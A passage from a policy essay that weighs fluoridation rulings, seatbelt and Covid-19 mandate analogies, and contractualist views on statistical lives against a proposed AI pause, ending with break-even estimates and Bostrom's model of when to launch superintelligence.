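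Campaigners petitioned the EPA in 2016 to ban fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and they sued when it refused. On September 24, 2024, Judge Edward Chen ruled in their favor, finding that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per liter poses "an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*. He said he was not concluding with certainty that fluoridated water is harmful. The ruling required the EPA to respond with some form of regulation but didn't specify what kind.

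Chen could go further than the toxicologists because he had to answer a different legal question. Regulators usually want a wide gap between the dose known to be hazardous and the dose people receive, because some people are more sensitive than others. The EPA's usual margin is a factor of ten. Chen took 4 milligrams per liter as a cautious estimate of the hazardous level. A tenth of that is 0.4, and fluoridated American tap water has 0.7, so he could find an unreasonable risk without proof of harm at 0.7.

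The statute also barred the judge from considering costs or benefits at that stage, so he could not weigh fluoride's dental benefits against its risks. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to whether fluoridation is proportionate.

The ruling lasted 20 months. The EPA appealed under President Biden and continued under President Trump, when it challenged Judge Chen's procedure but not his scientific findings. Both sides had eventually asked Chen to decide the case on the evidence from the first trial, held in 2020, but he insisted on waiting for the toxicology review and then held a second trial. The Ninth Circuit's *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), decided on May 21, held that he had abused his discretion by taking control of the case from the parties. The appeal judges sent the case back to him to decide on the first trial's evidence alone.

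E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* notes that this evidence excludes the toxicology review and every study published between the trials. The campaigners asked the appeal court to reconsider, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket page, *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), records that Justice Elena Kagan gave them until October 18 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The appeal judges' decision is not evidence that fluoridation is safe, because they did not consider that question.

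The EPA, which spent a decade resisting the campaigners' petition, is now reviewing much the same risk itself. In 2026 it published a plan for assessing fluoride's toxicity, which Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride* describes as a priority of the agency's head, Lee Zeldin.

### Votes that start it and votes that stop it

American towns held hundreds of referendums on fluoridation in the 1950s and 1960s, and voters rejected it in more than half of them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2007 report on public health recommended leaving the decision to local and regional democratic procedures, because the benefits and risks vary by place. A local vote gives the losers a fair hearing, and they can and often do try again.

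In Calgary, Canada, for example, voters rejected fluoridation four times between 1957 and 1971, approved it in 1989 and upheld it in 1998. The city council stopped it in 2011 without another vote. Seven years later, researchers found that about 65 percent of Calgary's second-graders had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55 percent in Edmonton, which had kept fluoridating its water. Supporters had predicted a gap in this direction, though other differences between the cities could also explain it. In a 2021 plebiscite, 62 percent of voters chose to bring fluoride back, and the city resumed adding it in mid-2025, after spending about 28 million Canadian dollars on equipment.

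Calgary's reversals were expensive and probably left some children with worse teeth, but they also let the city correct what most of its voters came to see as a mistake. Edmonton had made a different choice, so the two cities could be compared, which a national rule would have prevented.

Utah and Florida banned water fluoridation statewide in 2025, taking the decision away from local voters. Utah's ban, which took effect in May, overrode votes in Salt Lake and Davis counties, where residents had approved fluoridation in 2000. Florida's ban took effect in July. The Florida law does not mention fluoride, but it allows only additives that make water safe or improve its quality, which excludes a substance meant to treat the people who drink it.

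Utah tried to preserve individual choice by letting pharmacists prescribe fluoride supplements. The exchange was reasonable in principle, because families who wanted fluoride could get it and others could do without. But in 2025 the Food and Drug Administration threatened to ban such products for children under three, and then issued a warning "without new evidence", according to *Oral Fluoride and Community Water Fluoridation Access Among Children* (2026), a study in *JAMA Network Open*. It also reports that about 124 million Americans, or 37 percent, lack access to water with the recommended level of fluoride.

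*Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, an article in tdefender, reports that more than 80 communities have voted to end fluoridation since Chen's ruling. tdefender is a campaigning outlet, and its count, which includes the two states, may not be reliable. The votes show that acceptance is falling in some places. Neither they nor the decades of quiet acceptance before them are evidence of whether 0.7 milligrams per liter is harmful.

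### Reviewing a measure nobody notices

In 1992 the American dental researcher Kathryn Atchison argued that failing to fluoridate would be wrong unless tooth decay was no longer a public health problem. Few defenses of a public health measure state, as hers does, when they would stop applying. Someone still has to check whether that condition has been met, and officials have been slow to do so for fluoridation. From 1962 the federal government recommended between 0.7 and 1.2 milligrams per liter, depending on the local climate. It cut this to 0.7 everywhere in 2015, partly because people were getting fluoride from other sources, and by then fluoride toothpaste had been common for decades.

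England has a better arrangement, because the law requires officials to report on the health effects of fluoridation every four years. But the quality of a regular review depends on who conducts it. Patel and Dyer describe a complaint by Cheng, Chalmers and Sheldon (2007) that the British health department had funded organizations that promote fluoridation and reported research selectively. People who have spent their careers defending a measure may be slow to notice that it does less than it used to, and its longtime opponents are no better placed to judge it, so the reviewers should come from neither group.

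A standing restriction on AI would have the same problem. Sanders and Casar's bill would adjust its computing threshold every year, which is a form of review, but it has no equivalent for its superintelligence ban. If researchers later found a reliable way to control such systems, Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban. Until then, customers who wanted the technology would have no alternative comparable to filtered or bottled water, so some would probably keep campaigning for repeal, as fluoride's opponents have.

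Frequent review also increases the risk of dropping a measure that still works. Calgary could restart fluoridation after 14 years and prevent further decay. If the sponsors are right about superintelligence, a legislature that lifted the ban too early might not be able to restore it. This is a reason to require stronger evidence for lifting such a ban than for stopping fluoridation, though people who think the danger is imaginary will see that requirement as a way to keep a bad law forever.

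## Did the seatbelt comparison hold for Covid-19 measures?

In October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of Covid-19, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu argued that anyone who accepts compulsory seatbelts should accept compulsory vaccination. Their article, *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom*, was about familiar vaccines, such as those against measles and flu. By August 2021 the philosopher Peter Singer was using the same comparison to defend compulsory Covid vaccination, though the vaccines had been in general use for less than a year. The pandemic tested whether the comparison also held for new vaccines, and for closing schools and ordering whole populations to stay at home, as governments had done.

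### From the belt to the needle

Giubilini and Savulescu's argument has five steps:

1. Governments are right to make people wear seatbelts, or at least to make parents buckle up their children, even though a belt occasionally injures its wearer or traps someone in a burning car.
2. They are right because the burden is small and a belt is far more likely to save its wearer than to hurt them.
3. Vaccines against serious diseases are an equally good bet.
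4. People who refuse a vaccine endanger others more than people who refuse a belt.
5. No other difference between belts and vaccines is large enough to matter.

They conclude that governments may compel vaccination, for example by fining parents or keeping unvaccinated children out of school. They make an exception where enough people get vaccinated voluntarily to produce herd immunity, meaning so many are immune that the disease can't spread, because the principle of least infringement then counts against compulsion.

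The third step depends on figures that doctors collected over decades. The flu vaccine may cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyze, in one or two people per million doses, but flu causes the syndrome more often. Measles kills about one in 5,000 people it infects in rich countries and up to one in 100 in poor ones. Still, a government that compels millions of vaccinations will eventually injure a child who would otherwise have stayed healthy. Giubilini and Savulescu accept this. They think it fair to compensate such families without proof of fault, but deny that a government that pays has done wrong.

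The first step relies on children, who can't choose for themselves whether to wear a belt. This lets Giubilini and Savulescu avoid a dispute with some libertarians, who think adults have a right to leave their belts off. For adults, the argument depends much more on the fourth step. Belts do protect other people to some extent. One analysis of more than 100,000 crashes found that people in front seats were about five times as likely to die when those behind them were unbelted. But an infectious person can harm many more people than an unbelted one, including people who aren't in the same car.

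Giubilini and Savulescu also predict that most people would come to accept compulsory vaccination, though they concede that the history of seatbelts doesn't prove it. Their own example, Italy, offers mixed evidence. In 2017 Italy required childhood vaccines, with fines of up to 500 euros, and measles vaccination among two-year-olds rose by 4.4 percentage points in a year. Although the law was working, it lost political support before people had time to get used to it, and a new government suspended enforcement for a year in 2018.

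### Which objections apply only to vaccines?

One objection to the seatbelt comparison is that a vaccine is injected into the body, while a seatbelt stays outside it. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that skin patches may one day replace needles, that seatbelts and vaccines both keep foreign objects from damaging the body, and that the public interest sometimes outweighs bodily integrity. The first two replies are weak. A patch still puts a substance into the body, and people who appeal to bodily integrity are claiming a right to decide what enters their bodies, whether or not it would benefit them. Vaccination also can't be undone, whereas a driver can take off a seatbelt at the end of the trip. The third reply is sound, but in making it they concede that vaccination needs a stronger justification than wearing a seatbelt does.

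Informed consent is a more serious problem for the comparison. De Miguel Beriain (2022), in *Mandatory vaccination and the ‘seat belt analogy’ argument*, points out that an adult may refuse an amputation even if refusing will kill her. If paternalism justified compulsory Covid vaccines, a government could force a healthy woman to be vaccinated for her own good, yet she could refuse a cure once she was ill. This defeats the paternalistic case for compulsory vaccination of competent adults, unless its defenders would also give up the right to refuse treatment in the rest of medicine. He acknowledges that the objection doesn't apply to young children or to vaccination for the sake of other people. His claim that paternalism was acceptable in all areas of life until the 1980s is less convincing, because British MPs blocked seatbelt bills throughout the 1970s.

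He also objects that vaccines carry different risks for different people, and that doctors can often tell in advance who faces the higher risk. Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots. Denmark also suspended Moderna's vaccine for people under 18, and Sweden suspended it for people under 30, because of a possible risk of heart inflammation. Seatbelts protect nearly everyone about equally, and nobody can predict which wearers they will kill. This is a good argument against giving everyone the same vaccine, but a mandate that varied by age and exempted people with allergies would largely address this objection.

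Covid vaccines were also new. By August 2021 doctors had given billions of doses, enough to reveal even very rare clots, but they couldn't yet know how long protection would last or how well the vaccines would stop later variants from spreading. The fourth step of the argument depended on how well the vaccines stopped transmission. If a vaccine prevents severe illness but does little to stop transmission, forcing an informed adult to take it is mostly hard paternalism. De Miguel Beriain adds that people can avoid infecting others in other ways, such as regular testing. That is a fair use of the principle of least infringement, though he also lists confinement, which most people would find much worse than an injection.

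The effects of seatbelts, like those of vaccines, were once uncertain. Economists suspected that belts made drivers reckless, and it took years of crash statistics to largely settle the question. Another of de Miguel Beriain's objections also applies to seatbelts. He argues that if saving hospital resources justifies compulsion, it also justifies banning paragliding and downhill cycling. Enoch Powell said much the same in the seatbelt debates. The objection is a good reason to distrust the hospital-resources argument for either measure, but it doesn't distinguish compulsory vaccination from compulsory seatbelts.

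### Lockdowns and vaccine passes

Lockdowns had almost none of the features that make seatbelt laws easy to justify. They took work, school and company away from people who were mostly uninfected, and officials had only weeks of data when they ordered the first ones. In scale, urgency and incomplete evidence, an AI pause is much more like a lockdown than a seatbelt law. Defenders of lockdowns could mostly rely on the harm principle instead of paternalism, because anyone who went out could infect others. But they still needed reasons to think that a lockdown would work and that nothing milder would be enough.

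The United Kingdom locked down on March 23, 2020. A public inquiry led by Baroness Hallett concluded in November 2025 that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths by 48 percent, or about 23,000, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* by Garden Court North, a barristers' chambers that represents bereaved families. The figure comes from a model, and the inquiry had five years of hindsight, but it illustrates how waiting for better evidence can lead to more deaths. Ministers in March 2020, however, could already see the virus killing people in Italy. They disagreed about how fast it would spread and what to do, while people debating an AI pause often disagree about whether the danger exists.

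Vaccine passes came later and were less restrictive. From the summer of 2021, people in many countries had to show proof of vaccination to get into places such as restaurants and concerts. France, Germany and Italy also accepted alternatives, such as a recent negative test. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton et al., 2022) compared the number of people vaccinated in those three countries with an estimate of how many would have been vaccinated without the passes. The table gives the share of the population with at least one dose.

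| Country | When the government announced the pass | End of 2021 | End of 2021 without a pass (estimate) | Gain from the pass, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 13.0 (9.7–14.9) |
| Germany | 62.5% | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 (2.6–6.9) |
| Italy | 61.6% | 80.1% | 70.4% | 9.7 (5.4–12.3) |

The gains partly reflect later, stricter rules. In Germany the effect became statistically significant only in late November, when the pass requirement was extended to workplaces. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of 45 studies, reports that the same team credited the passes with preventing about 4,000 deaths in France, 1,300 in Italy and 1,100 in Germany, but warned that its analysis could not directly establish cause.

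Canada provides a better comparison, because its ten provinces announced their rules on different dates between August 5 and September 21, 2021. Weekly first doses rose by about 66 percent on average after an announcement, compared with provinces that had not yet made one. By the end of October the rules had added roughly 979,000 first doses, or 2.9 percent of everyone eligible, which is a lot given that more than 80 percent had already had a dose.

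Covid passes probably led more people to get vaccinated. In France and Italy they had the largest effect on younger people, who were at the least risk from Covid. The case for pressing younger people to get vaccinated therefore rested heavily on protecting others, and it weakened as the vaccines became less effective at stopping transmission.

High vaccine uptake also doesn't mean that people accepted the passes, since some got vaccinated to eat out or keep their jobs. Drivers came to accept belts largely through habit, but a vaccination takes a few minutes and most passes were gone within a year or so, so people had little chance to form a similar habit.

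### Did compulsion cost trust?

*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) reports a survey of German residents taken in the spring of 2020 and repeated that October and November, before European regulators had approved any vaccine. Support for compulsory vaccination fell between the two rounds, even though average new infections rose from about 1,100 a day to 16,500 and people who thought the pandemic was critical in their own area were much more likely to favor compulsion. People who had lost trust in public institutions tended to turn against compulsion. A fall in trust of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) went with a fall in support of a tenth of a standard deviation. The link with support for voluntary vaccination was half as strong. Both links are small, and the survey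 can't show that lost trust caused the change.

After a third survey, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) found in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* that many opponents had changed their minds, especially about voluntary vaccination. This suggests governments could have persuaded some of the people they later pressured.

Rains and Richards reported in 2024 that US state vaccine mandates had put people off later vaccines. They found lower uptake of Covid boosters and flu vaccines in states that had required Covid vaccination than in states that had banned such requirements. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran their analysis and found a mistake. They had adjusted for each state's Covid vaccination rate, which the mandates may have raised. If a state with a ban reached the same rate as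 a state with a mandate, its residents were probably keener on vaccines to begin with, and would get more flu shots even if the mandate put nobody off. Without the adjustment, the states with mandates had higher uptake of boosters and of flu vaccines for both adults and children.

Fitzgerald doesn't claim that mandates caused the higher uptake, since the two groups of states differ in many other ways. His correction removes one piece of evidence for a backlash, but others remain. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review of the research, finds that mandates raised total vaccination but may backfire where few people support them. In 2025, *Impact of vaccine mandates and removals on COVID-19 vaccine uptake in Australia* described measuring what happened after mandates ended as work still to be done.

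### Do nanny states get more cooperation?

Seatbelt and helmet laws might make people readier to accept the next restriction if they get used to being protected. Carmignani (2024) tested this idea in *Why nanny statism matters*, using 99 countries that had recorded no Covid deaths by March 1, 2020. He scored each country from 0 to 1 by how many of 21 kinds of protective law it had in 2019, such as helmet laws, vehicle safety standards and warning labels. With other factors at their averages, a country that scored 0.1 had a 38 percent chance of having adopted some Covid measure by March 1, and one that scored 0.7 had an 86 percent chance. The score made no significant difference to how strict the measures were. Countries that acted by that date had fewer deaths by the end of June.

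These results are weaker evidence for paternalism than they seem. Carmignani counted public information campaigns and international travel controls as measures, so a country that adopted measures early may not have coerced its own residents. On March 1 the average country scored only 11.4 out of 100 for strictness. Low-scoring countries also tended to be poor and badly governed. He adjusted for income and government effectiveness, but poor countries may have failed to record many of their Covid deaths.

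He also found that people reduced their movements more in countries with more protective laws, according to Google location data from April 1, 2020. That comparison did not adjust for income, and people in rich countries are more likely to have jobs they can do from home.

Even if the effect is real, it concerns whether people accept a measure, not whether the measure is justified. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, found that thirty years after reunification, people who had lived under state coercion in East Germany minded compulsory Covid measures less than West Germans did. Their greater acceptance of compulsion doesn't justify the East German government's coercion.

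### What kept consent and what lost it

Visible deaths helped persuade people to stay at home. Carmignani found that they did so more where more people had died, whatever the rules required. But the German surveys show that fear of the disease doesn't guarantee support for compulsory measures. Fear also fades, so a restriction that people accept while hospitals are full needs another source of support later.

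A requirement can be justified when it starts but not six months later, so end dates are important and someone has to be responsible for ending it. New Zealand's commission of inquiry found that some vaccine requirements were "applied too broadly and remained in place for too long", according to NZ Herald's *The Royal Commission of Inquiry into Covid-19 has released its first phase*. It concluded that they had harmed families, and that the resulting loss of trust may have made the country less able to respond to the next pandemic. The commission's second phase, which reported in March 2026, examined vaccine mandates and the lockdowns of late 2021 and counted them among the most divisive parts of the response (RNZ, 2026).

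In Britain that job fell mostly to ministers. They made England's first lockdown rules under a 1984 public health act, and the House of Commons didn't vote on them until more than five weeks after they took effect. The rules had a six-month time limit, and at first ministers had to review them every three weeks. Ministers replaced them in July 2020, before they expired. The British inquiry still recommended more control by Parliament, including time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on how ministers have used them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). The UK government has broadly agreed to the inquiry's recommendations. Emergency rules often can't wait for a full debate, but a legislature can vote soon afterwards and make the rules lapse unless it votes again. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would begin with a vote of Congress, which is an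 advantage over the British rules, but it has no fixed end date.

Compensation probably helped people bear the lockdowns. The British government paid up to 80 percent of the wages of employees who couldn't work, so many of them could afford to stay at home. It was less generous to people injured by vaccines, who during the pandemic received a flat £120,000, and only if the government judged them at least 60 percent disabled. If officials press people to take a small risk for the sake of others, those who are harmed have a strong claim to more than that. It is harder to know how much such payments affect the public's willingness to comply.

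Officials lost trust when they sounded more certain than they were. In March 2021 the director of the CDC said on television that vaccinated people did not carry the virus. Her agency qualified the claim within days, and by late July it was asking vaccinated people in many areas to wear masks indoors again. In the focus groups for *It’s not that I don’t trust vaccines*, some participants said they had little trust in the authorities because decisions seemed opaque and inconsistent. Others had obeyed curfews and travel bans whatever they thought of the government.

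Officials can lose public trust by sounding too sure that a vaccine is safe, as happened before Covid-19 with a vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne fever. *EXPERTISE, DISAGREEMENT, and TRUST IN VACCINE SCIENCE AND POLICY* recounts that some countries introduced it between 2015 and 2017, although at least one group of experts had warned that it might be dangerous. The harm they predicted occurred, and trust in vaccines generally collapsed in the affected communities. Admitting doubt at the start might have reduced uptake, but it would have left officials with some credibility when the harm appeared. Officials regulating AI would face the same choice, because experts disagree about the danger and some will turn out to be wrong.

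### Each addition needs its own reason

Seatbelt laws show that a government may sometimes impose a trivial burden for a large benefit. Compulsory measles vaccination also intrudes on the body, but protecting other people can justify that. With compulsory Covid vaccination, it was also uncertain how well the vaccine protected other people, so defenders needed evidence on transmission and had to keep checking it as the virus changed. Lockdowns imposed an enormous burden, so the seatbelt comparison could not help justify them. Their defenders had to show that the virus was deadly, that it was spreading fast and that milder measures would fail.

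Giubilini and Savulescu partly recognized this, since they limited their argument to serious diseases and to vaccines with good safety records. The comparison became a problem when others used it without those limits. An AI pause would not enter anyone's body or keep anyone at home, so in those respects it needs less justification than the Covid measures did. But officials in 2020 could count the dead and watch infections fall after a lockdown, while supporters of an AI pause have to justify acting against a catastrophe that has not happened, and neither seatbelt laws nor Covid measures provide that justification.

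## How should statistical lives be counted, and does AI risk have the same shape?

In 1968 the American economist Thomas Schelling compared two appeals for money. In the first, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with coins for her. In the second, Massachusetts hospitals will get worse without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die, but few people offer money. In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) credits Schelling's essay with two terms that philosophers still use. An identified life is that of a known person at high risk, like the girl. A statistical life is one expected death averted by lowering risk across many people, without anyone knowing whose death it would have been. If a safety rule lowers the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for each of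 5,000 people, it saves five statistical lives.

Seatbelt laws and tobacco taxes save statistical lives. Advocates of an AI pause often make their case in the same terms, multiplying a small cut in risk by a very large number of people.

### The trapped miner

In August 2010, a collapse at the San José mine in northern Chile trapped 33 men about 700 meters underground. Rescuers brought all of them up after 69 days, at a reported cost of around $20 million, while much of the world watched on television. Spending the same money on making Chile's mines safer might have saved more miners, but nobody could have known which ones.

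In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson compares rescuing one trapped miner with equally expensive safety work that would cut the risk of death by almost one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. Either choice saves about one life on average. Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner because he thinks an extra chance of survival matters more to someone with little chance than to someone who will probably live anyway. The same idea explains why many people would toss a coin for a kidney that two patients need equally. It supports the rescue when the expected numbers of lives saved are equal or close, and Stefánsson accepts that other considerations can outweigh it.

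Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler took the opposite view in 2009, in a dispute over AIDS funding in Africa. A fixed budget would save more people if it went to preventing infections than to treating those already ill. They thought this was enough reason to put prevention first because, as Żuradzki quotes them, "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Others answered that it would be unfair to abandon people who are sick now, even if prevention saved more lives.

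People favor identified lives even when they have no photograph or other details of the person. In a 2003 experiment by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, participants gave more when the recipient had already been chosen than when the choice was still to come, although they knew they would never learn anything about that person. This makes the preference look more like a quirk than like sympathy. Brock and Wikler are right, at least about public health, because an official who gave statistical lives much less weight would have little reason to require seatbelts.

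### Rose's prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1981 that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. He called this the prevention paradox.

In a hypothetical country, 60 million people travel by car without seat belts and 3,000 of them die in crashes each year, a yearly risk of 50 in a million per person. If belts cut that risk by 45 percent, a law that got everyone to wear one would save 1,350 people a year, but it would lower each person's yearly risk by only 22.5 in a million, or about 1 in 44,000. Over 60 years that adds up to roughly 1 in 740, so about 739 of every 740 people would put on a belt several times a day for 60 years without it ever saving their lives.

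Officials can't avoid the paradox by focusing on the people in most danger. Suppose one million of the travelers are reckless and account for 500 of the deaths. Each of them is almost 12 times as likely to die as anyone else, but 2,500 of the deaths are still among the other 59 million, because there are so many of them. Putting seat belts on only the reckless travelers would save 225 people.

Seat belt laws are for each driver's own good, but they benefit any one driver so little that the case for them depends heavily on adding up the benefits to millions of people. Some philosophers doubt that morality allows adding benefits across people in this way.

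### Judging a policy by each person's prospects

The best-known theory that restricts adding up harms across people is the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. He holds that an act is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, a contractualist compares the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest any one person has against the alternative. Because only individual complaints are compared, a million people's headaches can't together outweigh one person's death.

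Contractualists disagree about how to state a complaint when the outcome is uncertain. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante version, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. The ex post version considers what happens to the people who end up harmed, however unlikely that harm was for each of them.

Vaccination shows the appeal of the ex ante version. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death, so about 100 children will die. Beforehand, the vaccine is a good bet for every child, so an ex ante contractualist can approve it. An ex post contractualist has to answer the complaint of a child who dies, which seems stronger than any complaint about a non-fatal illness.

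But the ex ante version favors identified people too strongly, as Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. In Francis's example, a lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save those 800, whoever they turn out to be, or save Ted, a Californian who otherwise faces certain death. Each New Yorker's risk is only 1 in 10,000, so none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as Ted's, and an ex ante contractualist has to save Ted. With a large enough population, the same reasoning would favor saving Ted's left hand over saving a trillion lives.

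Frick doesn't accept these conclusions. He thinks individual complaints are only one part of morality, and that the good of saving more people can outweigh them. Francis replies that if the good of saving more people already gives the right answers, it is unclear why anyone needs to consider individual complaints. They both agree that 800 unnamed people can outweigh Ted.

Zameska (2025) makes a newer, ex post argument against equal counting in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. In the paper's example, you must either fire a revolver once at the person in front of you, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is a sixth of a life either way. Zameska says a contractualist must destroy the box, because contractualism requires people to justify themselves to actual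 individuals. The box may be empty, in which case firing the gun would endanger a real person without protecting anyone.

This gives contractualists a limited reason to favor identified lives when they know that the identified person exists but don't know whether the alternative would endanger anyone. It hardly applies to road safety, since some people will certainly die in a country with thousands of road deaths a year. Zameska's view also seems to require destroying the box, even if it had a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people, rather than exposing one person to a one-in-six risk. He regards this as a general problem with refusing to add up harms, and concedes that a reader could take it as a reason to reject contractualism, which seems the better response.

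### One event shared by everyone

Road deaths happen in many separate crashes. Human extinction would be a single event that killed everyone, so anything that lowers its probability lowers every person's risk by the same amount. If *N* people are alive and a pause lowers the probability of extinction by *d*, the pause saves *N* × *d* lives in expectation.

Suppose *d* is one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people, the pause saves 82 million lives in expectation. It also lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 100, which is about 440 times the reduction from wearing a seat belt for a year in the invented country, and seven times the reduction from wearing one for sixty years. So if the risk is real and a pause would reduce it by that much, the benefit to each person is not small, and the prevention paradox doesn't arise in its usual form. An official could tell a citizen that the pause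 was for her own good without counting the benefit to anyone else.

The paradox returns if *d* is tiny. A pause that cut the risk by 1 in 44,000 would save about 185,000 lives in expectation, but it would benefit each person no more than wearing a seat belt for one year.

"Expected" also means something different in the two cases. The belt law would save close to 1,350 people every year. A pause that cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point would have a 99 percent chance of making no difference to whether humanity survived and a 1 percent chance of saving everybody. (How anyone could estimate *d* is a question about evidence, and a hard one.)

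Lives saved from extinction are therefore an odd kind of statistical life, because we know who would die in an extinction but can't identify the drivers a seat belt law saved. In a case from Francis with the same structure, all eight million New Yorkers face a single 1-in-10,000 chance of dying together, 100 Texans face certain death, and you can either remove the risk to New York or save the Texans. Adding up expected lives saved favors New York, by 800 to 100. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favor the Texans, the first because each New Yorker's risk is so small, and the second because probably nobody in New York will die. Francis thinks both views are wrong, and that even a small risk of death should count when the alternative is that other people die.

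Zameska's argument gives no reason to discount extinction for people already alive. They certainly exist and only their fate is uncertain, so they are more like the person facing the revolver than the one who may be in the box. The argument would matter more for future generations, whom this count leaves out.

### Bed nets or extinction

People who advise donors have debated whether contractualists should give priority to preventing extinction. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that they should not. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Rethink Priorities asks donors to imagine telling a desperately poor person, whose child may well die as a result, that the money has gone to reducing extinction risk instead. On an optimistic estimate, donations might lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000, so each person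 gains very little. A child in a malarial area may gain much more from a net.

Critics in the online debate replied that most bed nets don't save a life either, so a strict ex ante contractualist might do better to spend the money on a few needy people he knows, whose prospects he could greatly improve. They also raised the objection about Ted, that no theory should put one known person ahead of a million unknown ones. The defense was that the argument shows only that anyone who gives contractualism some weight has a reason not to spend everything on preventing extinction, not that contractualism is true.

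That conclusion is sensible for donations, but a law that paused every leading AI developer might change the probability of extinction far more than a donation could. The strongest complaint against the law would come from patients who might have lived if AI had produced a cure sooner, not from children without bed nets. A contractualist would have to compare what those patients lose with what everyone gains.

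### Deaths caused by delay

If advanced AI would speed up medicine, a pause costs lives as well as saving them. Suppose that it delays the benefits by *T* years, that *M* people die each year, and that AI would have prevented a share *f* of those deaths. The delay then costs *f* × *T* × *M* lives. The pause saves *N* × *d*. The two are equal when

*d* = *fTM* / *N*,

so a pause saves lives overall only if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than this.

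If *N* is 8.2 billion, *M* is 60 million, *T* is one year and *f* is one half, then 30 million people die because of the delay, and the break-even reduction is about 0.37 percentage points. All four inputs are assumptions. *N* and *M* are close to current figures, but *f* is a guess, and both results change in proportion to it.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (*f*) | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
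|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 million | 0.007 percentage points (1 in 14,000) |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points (1 in 1,400) |
| 25% | 15 million | 0.18 percentage points (1 in 550) |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 percentage points (1 in 270) |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points (1 in 140) |

The break-even figure is the amount of risk the pause has to remove, not the total risk. If *f* is one half and the probability of extinction is 10 percent, a one-year pause has to eliminate about a twenty-seventh of the risk. If the probability is 1 percent, it has to eliminate more than a third. If the probability is below 0.37 percent, a one-year pause loses more lives than it saves, even if it eliminates the risk entirely.

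The years that new treatments take to reach patients do not lower *f*. Suppose a cure takes ten years to spread around the world. If researchers discover it a year later, every stage of its spread comes a year later too, and the delay still results in a full year of the deaths that the cure would prevent each year once it had spread everywhere. Progress that would happen anyway does lower *f*. Medical researchers would go on working with the models that Sanders and Casar's bill leaves in use, so only deaths that newer models alone would prevent belong in the count.

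The sum also counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a new heart drug might give one of them ten more years, while the average person alive today would lose about forty years to extinction. If we count years instead of lives, the break-even for *f* = 0.5 falls from 0.37 to about 0.09 percentage points. It returns to 0.37 if AI could reverse aging, because someone who died during the pause would then lose as long a future as someone who died in an extinction.

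Finally, *d* could be negative. Developers might move to countries with fewer safeguards, or chips might accumulate during the halt and allow a sudden jump in progress when it ends. A pause that made extinction more likely would be worse than no pause on both sides of the calculation.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The fullest attempt at this kind of accounting comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger widely known. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since a healthy person can simply decline to play. Humanity is more like a heart patient considering risky surgery, he argues, because about 170,000 people already die every day. (That is 62 million a year,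 slightly more than the figure used above.)

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 with it. The second figure is roughly how long people would live if they always had the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any extinction risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence only raised the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

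The 97 percent figure shows the problem with judging a plan by average life expectancy. A plan that was certain to kill 96 out of every 100 people so that the other four could live 1,400 years would also raise the average, from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would think it justified. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the fraction of people who die. But he doesn't treat his first model as final, and his later ones allow for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives.

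The first model bears on the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill. For a temporary pause, his second model is more relevant. It assumes that safety research gradually lowers the risk, and asks how long to wait. If *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which research shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

(1/*r*) × ln( *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ),

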